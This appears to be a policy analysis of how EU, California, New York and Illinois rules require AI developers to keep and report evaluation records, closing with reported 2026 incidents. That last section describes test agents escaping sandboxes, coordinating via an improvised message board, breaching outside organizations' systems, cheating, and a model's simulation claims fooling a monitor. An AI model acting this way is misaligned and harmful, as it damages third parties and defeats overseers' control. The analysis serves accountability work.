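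However, the form has no field for evaluation results. It consists of tick boxes and short answers, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. It covers the data used for testing, including the number of data points and how they were selected, and has a line for evaluation code, but only if the provider makes that code available to others. The chapter leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the safety chapter. For other models, a provider could fill in every field without giving a score, although Article 53 requires the documentation to include results.

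The "model authenticity" field comes close to providing the hash that would tie a test to a product. In it, the provider gives any available evidence of the model's origin. A company that publishes its weights would supply a secure hash of the exact file. A company that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, can supply a web address. The address identifies the service, but the company can change the model behind it at any time, so the address cannot show which checkpoint customers were using on a given day.

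The rules on handling the information have similar limits. Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations", such as disk damage or careless edits. Signatories do not have to deposit hashes of the information with an outside party, which would expose deliberate alterations. Under Measure 1.2, the AI Office receives requested information "in its most up-to-date form", so it should name the date in its request if it wants the version from the day of release.

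### The Model Report

For the most capable models, the more important document is the Safety and Security Model Report, a confidential counterpart to the public safety report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the Code, describes its contents. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market, unredacted except where national security laws require redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore compare the two and look for bad results the company left out of the public version.

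A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead with the model and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the test results, so customers may have been using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees those results.

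The full report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also describe the tests and tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and how scores compare across model versions and settings. These requirements go well beyond Annex XI and cover a good part of the log described in the previous section. They also make selective reporting riskier, since a company that omits a relevant result breaks its commitment. But the company still decides what is relevant, and the Code does not expressly mention discarded runs.

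Measure 7.3 of the Code requires signatories to supply, with each report, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also supply any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and "a sufficiently large number of random samples" if "subsequently asked by the AI Office". The stated purpose is to help others interpret the results independently. For a test of an agent, a sample can be a whole transcript, which the Code calls a trajectory.

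This is the only provision in the EU rules on these models that entitles the regulator to raw test material without a formal information request. From five transcripts out of 100, the AI Office could spot a broken tool or a strange scoring rule, but it would not see the other 95 runs. The signatory draws the samples, and the Code gives the AI Office no way to check that the draw was random. The Code also does not define "sufficiently large" or set a deadline for the AI Office to request samples.

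The provision on later requests still matters because a company can supply further samples only if it has kept the transcripts. A signatory that deleted them the day after filing its report could not honor its promise to supply more on request. This is the best argument in the text for an implied duty to retain transcripts, but it does not establish how long they must be kept.

The Code's standard for test quality requires signatories to ensure that their full evaluations are reproducible, meaning that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Signatories can show this by securely releasing to the AI Office "adequate amounts" of evaluation data and code, along with documentation of the test environment and the elicitation techniques. A successful peer review or the use of public technical standards and tools may also be enough, so a company could meet the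 standard without giving the AI Office its code.

Signatories to the Code must normally have independent evaluators test the model too, and must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of those tests without the evaluators' express permission. This rule protects the independence of the tests, for instance by preventing the company from training on the questions, but it also means that the transcripts may exist only on the evaluators' computers. The Code sets no retention period for the evaluators' own records, though it requires signatories to include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

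Judgements such as "the risk is acceptable" become somewhat easier to check because the company must justify them in detail, describe how it decided to proceed, and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Suppose it writes that the risk is acceptable as long as outsiders cannot reliably get past its biology filter. If someone publishes a reliable method a year later, the AI Office can hold the company to that condition without deciding whether the original judgement was right.

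The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the full process. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes, and the company must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it.

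Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework and every update to it, with version numbers and dates, so the office can establish which version applied on the day a model was released. At least once a year after release, they must assess whether they followed the framework and record any cases where they did not, with the reasons. This assessment would be very useful to an examiner, but the Code does not expressly require companies to send it to the AI Office, which may have to ask for it.

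### How long the records must last

Measure 10.1 requires signatories of the safety chapter to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they carry out under that chapter, including the strategies and results, for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The wording covers the lighter tests that companies run on intermediate checkpoints as well as the full tests before release.

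The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes Measure 10.1 as a duty to retain "detailed records of safety and risk management activities" for ten years. The measure itself is narrower and applies the ten-year period to descriptions of the architecture, the model's integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safeguards. The Code's clearest rule against overwriting old documents is in Measure 1.1, which covers the form without test scores. Measure 10.1 covers the description that includes the scores, but it requires only that the description be "retained" and does not mention previous versions.

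Decision records get even less protection. Signatories must "keep track of" their processes, measures and key decisions, but this requirement comes after the ten-year rule and has no retention period of its own. They need not keep the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks, which could be years after a decision. A summary written that late is poor evidence of what staff believed at the time.

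Developers must keep records of serious incidents for a shorter minimum of five years, counted from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. The records must cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The commitment applies throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Code defines as including development before release, so it may well cover a model's escape during testing.

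According to the Code's recital on incident reporting, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Signatories must therefore keep "all relevant information gathered" under the incident-reporting commitment, which could include raw logs. The Code has no such wording for ordinary test records, although the same reasoning applies just as well to evaluations.

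The following dates apply to a model that an American signatory of the whole Code places on the EU market on 1 September 2026.

| Record | Source of the period | Earliest date for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Representative's copy of the technical documentation | Article 54 | 1 September 2036 |
| Previous versions of the Model Documentation | Measure 1.1 | 1 September 2036 |
| Description of evaluations and results | Measure 10.1 | 1 September 2036 |
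| Records of an incident on 1 March 2027, documented on 10 March | Measure 9.4 | 10 March 2032 |
| Transcripts and grading code from evaluations | None | None stated |
| Released weights and tested checkpoints | None | None stated |

The Code's rules on testing after release come closest to protecting weights. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. They therefore need to keep both versions while the model is on the market, except where the model is no riskier than one already assessed. But monitoring under the Code ends when the company retires the model. A company that retired its model after 16.4 months, the median that Ku and Siddiqui found, could then delete the model but would have to keep a description of its tests for more than eight and a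 half years longer.

### Who has signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's website lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the Model Report, the samples and Measure 10.1, but not the documentation form or the rule on keeping the form's previous versions.

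The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office will receive, because many of the 21 are small companies whose models probably do not pose systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for the most capable models.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As of January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act still binds these companies for any covered model they place on the EU market. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. xAI must do the same for the duties covered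 by the chapters it did not sign.

Neither article defines what counts as adequate. A company could submit a file that follows Annex XI closely and argue that the Act requires nothing else. Because the company would not have promised to supply samples, the AI Office would have to demand transcripts under its general power to request information. A ten-year retention period would apply to the file only if the company were based outside the EU and had a representative.

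### Models released before August 2025

The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Models that were already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026.

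The transition covers some of the models whose safety reports drew the most attention. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. A model released in May 2025 and retired after 16.4 months would go off sale around the end of September 2026, ten months before its provider had to have the documentation ready. By that deadline, the staff who ran the tests may have left and the company may have deleted the logs. Whoever writes the file may have to work largely from the published safety report, in which case the file could not be used to check the report independently.

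### Is a description enough?

One argument for requiring only a description is that Annex XI repeatedly uses that word, and a company should be able to tell from the law which files it must keep before it risks a fine for deleting one. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the level of detail in documentation should also match the risk. Reviewing every record would take a lot of staff time. The developer in the previous section's example produced 50,000 transcripts for one model, and reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. A regulator with a small technical team may learn more from a clear 100-page account, followed by pointed questions. If the answers do not satisfy it, it can demand further information or test the model itself.

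The opposing argument is that the same company writes both the safety report and the technical documentation. If the report gives 6 successes in 100 runs and the documentation repeats that figure, the match shows only that the company is consistent. Both documents could contain the same scoring error or leave out the same 20 runs. Further questions help only if the company still has records to consult besides its own summary, and a new test of the model cannot establish what the company saw before release. The point about staff is also weaker than it looks, since the regulator does not have to read every transcript the company keeps. It can pick 50 at random, or wait until an incident gives it a reason to look.

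The narrow reading fits the Act better. Article 53 contains neither a retention period nor any mention of logs, whereas the Act's rules for high-risk systems impose such duties expressly. The wider reading has more support for signatories of the safety chapter, because they promised to provide further samples on request and because the Code calls for "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A signatory would have difficulty defending a decision to delete its transcripts within weeks of release, but probably not a decision to delete them after three years.

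As a matter of evidence, the wider reading is clearly right about reported results, because an examiner cannot verify them from a description. A description is more useful for checking judgements, since much of that work is seeing what the company assumed and whether its reasoning is coherent.

The EU could close the gap without passing another law. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend Annex XI "in light of evolving technological developments" by delegated act, a faster procedure for technical changes. The Commission could add evaluation logs to the annex's list, although setting a retention period for providers might still require changing the Act. The Code is easier to revise. Its safety chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in July 2027. One added sentence in Measure 10.1 could extend the ten-year retention period to the transcripts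 and grading code behind each reported result.

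## What California requires developers to keep and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, mainly requires developers to publish certain documents, send certain reports to Cal OES, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, apart from the retention rule for redacted passages. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 does not require developers to compile technical documentation on each model and hold it ready for a regulator.

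Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law therefore barely covers a safety report's claims about political bias or bad medical advice.

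### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of these subjects, and according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

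The duty to comply makes the company's promises legally binding, so an examiner has to know which version of the framework applied. The law leaves a small gap here, because a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. If a company relaxed its biology threshold on 1 June, released a model on 10 June and published the change on 30 June, customers would judge the release by the old threshold for 20 days. SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. It also doesn't require the company to keep old versions, although anybody can save a copy of a published page.

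The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers can include it in their safety report. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the other steps they took under the framework.

The law requires "summaries", but they do not have to include the number of runs, the elicitation methods or the identity of the tested checkpoint. For the hacking test from the earlier sections, "the model succeeded in 6 of 100 runs" would certainly meet this duty. A sentence stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold would probably meet it too. A company can therefore comply without making any claim precise enough to check against a log.

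A developer must produce a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties, so a model it uses only internally doesn't need one. The developer must explain in its framework how much modification of an existing model triggers a new report, which gives it considerable influence over that threshold.

### The five-year rule

Developers may redact the documents they publish under the law, without prior approval, when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must "retain the unredacted information for five years". The five years most naturally run from the date of publication, though the text doesn't set a starting date.

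Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027. Its report states that the model found the secret string in 6 of 100 runs after testers gave it a certain tool, but the company redacts the description of the tool. The company must keep the unredacted description until 1 March 2032. An investigator who obtained it could judge whether the redacted text contained a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

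But the company could delete all 100 transcripts on 2 March 2027, along with the grading script and the tested checkpoint, without breaking the five-year rule, because none of them was ever part of a published document. If it had published the transcripts in an appendix with the hazardous steps blacked out, it would have to keep those steps. The rule therefore covers test records only to the extent that the company chose to publish them, and an examiner usually most needs the unpublished records.

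The rule also makes it easier to omit a bad result than to redact it. A company that redacts the result has to say that it removed something, give a reason and keep the original. If the company never mentions the result, none of these duties apply. The omission may make the report misleading, which the law forbids separately, but the law does not require the company to keep the evidence that would prove it.

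The rule also doesn't cover the reports that developers send to Cal OES, since those reports aren't published, though Cal OES has its own copies.

### Reports to Cal OES

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they inform Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable schedule." The summaries cover a period that safety reports often miss, when staff are using a model before its public release. The law does not prescribe what an assessment must include, so the content of the summaries depends on which assessments the company carries out.

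All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

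The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company that is slow to read its logs can report later without missing the deadline.

The bar for reporting is high. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable under the first item unless someone is hurt. An agent that breaks out of a test network and damages another company's servers may not qualify under any of the four items, unless it deceived its developer or the damage was enormous. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers this a mistake.

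The incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to attach logs. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because signatories must keep the inputs and outputs behind a serious incident.

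Members of the public can also use the reporting portal. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the three-month rule for summaries but provides no template and sets no minimum content.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, the law through which journalists and others obtain government documents. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature reasoned that these documents could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. The secrecy makes verification harder, because outsiders cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

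Only officials can make that comparison, and the law's rules for sharing the material are incomplete. The law expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries. It is unclear whether Cal OES could give the Attorney General a summary that contradicted a company's safety report, though an investigator would seem to have a need to know.

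An annual report will give the public anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. Nobody will be able to use these reports to check a particular safety report, and because so few companies are above the compute threshold, hiding their identities may leave little more than a count of incidents.

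### Can Cal OES demand the underlying records?

SB 53 does not give Cal OES that power. The office must run the reporting channel, review developers' incident reports, protect the confidential ones and write the annual report. It can adopt regulations only to designate federal rules on incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead. That rule need not require any report to California, so the state could receive fewer records than it does now.

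Cal OES can surely ask developers questions about the incident reports it must review, but SB 53 sets no deadline for answering and no penalty for refusing. The duty to "review" arguably implies a power to ask such questions, especially since the law instructs courts to construe it liberally, but that one word is weak support for a power to compel a company to hand over documents. If Cal OES receives a summary stating that internal use poses little risk, it cannot use this law to obtain the tests behind it. The state's practical route to such records is the Attorney General, who used an investigative subpoena against OpenAI.

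Employees can also give regulators information. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop them from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and may not retaliate if they do. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation. Someone who had seen the discarded runs could tell the Attorney General which records to ask for. An outside evaluator on contract could do the same but does not fit the law's definition of a covered employee.

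Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting such concerns anonymously. They must send an employee who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties should leave dated documents showing what staff objected to and when management knew, which is the kind of evidence needed in a dispute over good faith. SB 53 sets no retention period for these documents.

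### False statements and penalties

California bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about their implementation of, or compliance with, their framework. The ban covers statements outside published documents too, so a remark in an interview or a sentence in a report to Cal OES could violate it.

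A developer is not liable for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An engineer who sincerely believes a score from an obviously broken script is acting in good faith, but reporting that score may not be reasonable. If a company publishes a score that any competent reader of the logs would have accepted, while privately believing that the model had deliberately underperformed, the statement might look reasonable but would not be in good faith.

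The ban is easier to enforce against some claims than others. Evaluation logs can disprove a claimed result, and hashes and conversion records can disprove a claim to have tested the released version. Claims of adherence are covered most directly, because a large developer that breaks its framework is liable for the breach and for any claim that it complied. A claim that the risk is low is much harder to disprove, because the state would probably have to show that the company's own staff did not believe it or that no reasonable person could have.

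In every case the proof is in records that SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep. The law also leaves open who has to prove good faith. If the developer does, deleting its logs could remove the evidence it needs for its defense, so a careful lawyer will tell it to keep them. If the state has to disprove good faith, deletion may help the company. Courts can draw unfavorable conclusions when a party destroys evidence that it knows a case will need, but they may not do so for a routine deletion two months after release, before anybody has complained.

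The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company at the revenue threshold of $500 million, each violation would cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so the state might treat a safety report with ten false sentences as one violation or as ten.

The penalty clause in SB 53 has two gaps. First, it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and lies about its catastrophic risks breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it, though other laws may apply. Second, the clause penalizes only failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework. It does not cover failing to keep redacted information. The Attorney General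 could argue that a redacted document is "compliant" only if the company has met all the conditions for redacting it, including the five-year rule. That argument is reasonable, but a company could answer that the document was compliant when it was published.

A company can close part of this gap itself. If it promises in its framework to keep evaluation logs for three years but deletes them after one, it has failed to comply with the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. That would make the promise more enforceable than the statute's own retention rule. The company could still withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework with a justification.

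### Does the law lack verification?

The main criticism comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but offers no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Enforcement has to start from news reports, whistleblower tips or the Attorney General's suspicions, so it will probably reach only fairly egregious cases. ARI also objects that the commitments can be empty. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and a company with a better framework can drop an inconvenient promise by publishing an update. Confirming that such a company had followed its framework would not make the public any safer.

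ARI objects to copying SB 53 into federal law, which is harder to amend, but calls the law a good first step for California. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, published by Stanford Law School in January 2026, scores the law against ten principles of AI governance and reaches a similar verdict, describing the result as "foundational but limited".

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defense of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe what they call an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence on which legislators can base later rules. In their account, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices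 and disclose the evidence, while the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". John Bailey makes a related point in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that when a technology outpaces detailed rules, lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency from its developers.

Ziosi and colleagues consider the law unfinished. They want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also stress early decisions about implementation, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident information. Some of the writers now have a stake in the outcome. Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's 2025 study, has joined Anthropic.

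Both camps draw on that study. The Carnegie report takes its title and approach from it, and ARI quotes Bommasani and colleagues on the need for independent verification.

ARI is right about the current law. A government body that receives a summary and may sue over it has a reason to verify the summary but no routine way to do it, and the word "empowers" overstates what the statute provides. The OpenAI suit also fits ARI's prediction, since it arose from an attack on another company rather than from a regular check of a safety report.

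The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, because next year's models will need different ones. It is a weak argument against a retention duty, which would require a company to keep the logs of whatever tests it ran without prescribing any method. Keeping transcripts would cost a few dollars a year by the estimate given earlier. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later decisions, letting companies delete the best evidence works against that purpose.

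California has since begun to address the gap by regulating auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws in the second week of September. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

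California's requirements could change. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that even OpenAI had called for amending SB 53 to "expand safeguards". On 18 November the state published recommendations, which are summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, have the state set baseline standards, and widen incident reporting. These are proposals, and the headline items do not include a retention period for test records, although a verifier who arrives after release will need those records.

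### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws on the same pattern, with the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main retention rule | Redacted information, five years | Redacted information, five years | Audit report, life of the model plus five years |
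| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | Office within the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required much more record-keeping than California does. According to PYMNTS, developers would have had to maintain detailed testing records and keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final version follows California instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*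 (2026) describes grounds for redaction and a five-year rule that nearly match those in SB 53, so New York does no more than California to stop a developer from deleting unpublished transcripts.

New York's regulator is in a stronger position, though. The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers there must send their internal-use summaries every three months unless the Department of Financial Services agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can choose another schedule itself. The department can also write rules on reporting, which Cal OES cannot. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the law as letting the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". That wording might allow a rule requiring developers to report a sample of raw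 transcripts with each assessment, as signatories of the EU's Code already do.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must explain each deviation from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

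The annual audit is the systematic check that ARI found missing in California, but it checks compliance with the law. An auditor can confirm that a company published a summary of its hacking test and followed its framework without recounting the 100 runs. The retention rule that Levi and colleagues describe covers the audit report, not the logs the auditor consulted. A company that expects an audit every year has a reason to keep its test records until the auditor has seen them. After that, an examiner may have only the auditor's account of the records.

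## What re-examined records revealed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched records of past runs and found events that their staff had missed, or had seen but not understood.

### OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and got into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led staff to investigate. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

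Staff then reviewed the records of training and evaluation runs, including the models' actions, final outputs and reasoning traces. They traced the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on what became an improvised message board. Agents meant to work separately shared information there, and some obtained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs the company missed and failed to act on.

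The security team accidentally wiped the message board while repairing outage damage. OpenAI could still date the first message and publish the agent's reasoning from that moment, presumably because it stored the run's records elsewhere.

Results from older models helped explain the agents' behavior. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198, which suggests that agents with apparently impossible tasks drove much of the activity. A published average score would not show which tasks every model had failed.

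OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its automated monitor, then ran the monitor over old training records. Complex cheating and severe forms of unauthorized communication had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. The evidence was already in the logs, but the company did not know what to look for until the incident.

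The list of affected organizations grew as the work continued. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers additional third parties whose credentials the agents had used in the attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations by 30 September. The company sent them where its models had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. The figure counts organizations, so it is not directly comparable with the number of incidents in California's lawsuit.

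A regulator had also missed an earlier event in May, when OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required.

### Anthropic's three searches

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. They notified all three organizations on 27 July and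 published the findings on 30 July.

The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and without the transcripts they might never have found out.

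The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. An examiner who picked 50 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed about 15,400 transcripts for a 50% chance. The five random samples per test that the EU's Code of Practice requires are therefore useful for catching a broken scoring script, but an examiner looking for rare events needs to search the whole collection because samples that small will almost never include them.

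The first search was also incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this incident about seven months later, and only because METR was going to look at the records.

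In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 900 working years at ten minutes each.

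The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents shows that the method can detect events like them, but it is weaker evidence about events that look different. The company also separately tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude the same.

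### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend). The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of the exercise, and the company largely accepted this. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

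The new explanation came partly from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the stored transcript, changed some of the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing.

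Resampling also weakened a July finding that Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers restarted the same run, the model usually continued. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one run, and the model's behavior varies between runs.

These experiments required the models as well as the transcripts. Anthropic still had both, but its promise to preserve weights might not cover an early checkpoint, such as the version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident. The company had not yet investigated that incident as deeply as the other three.

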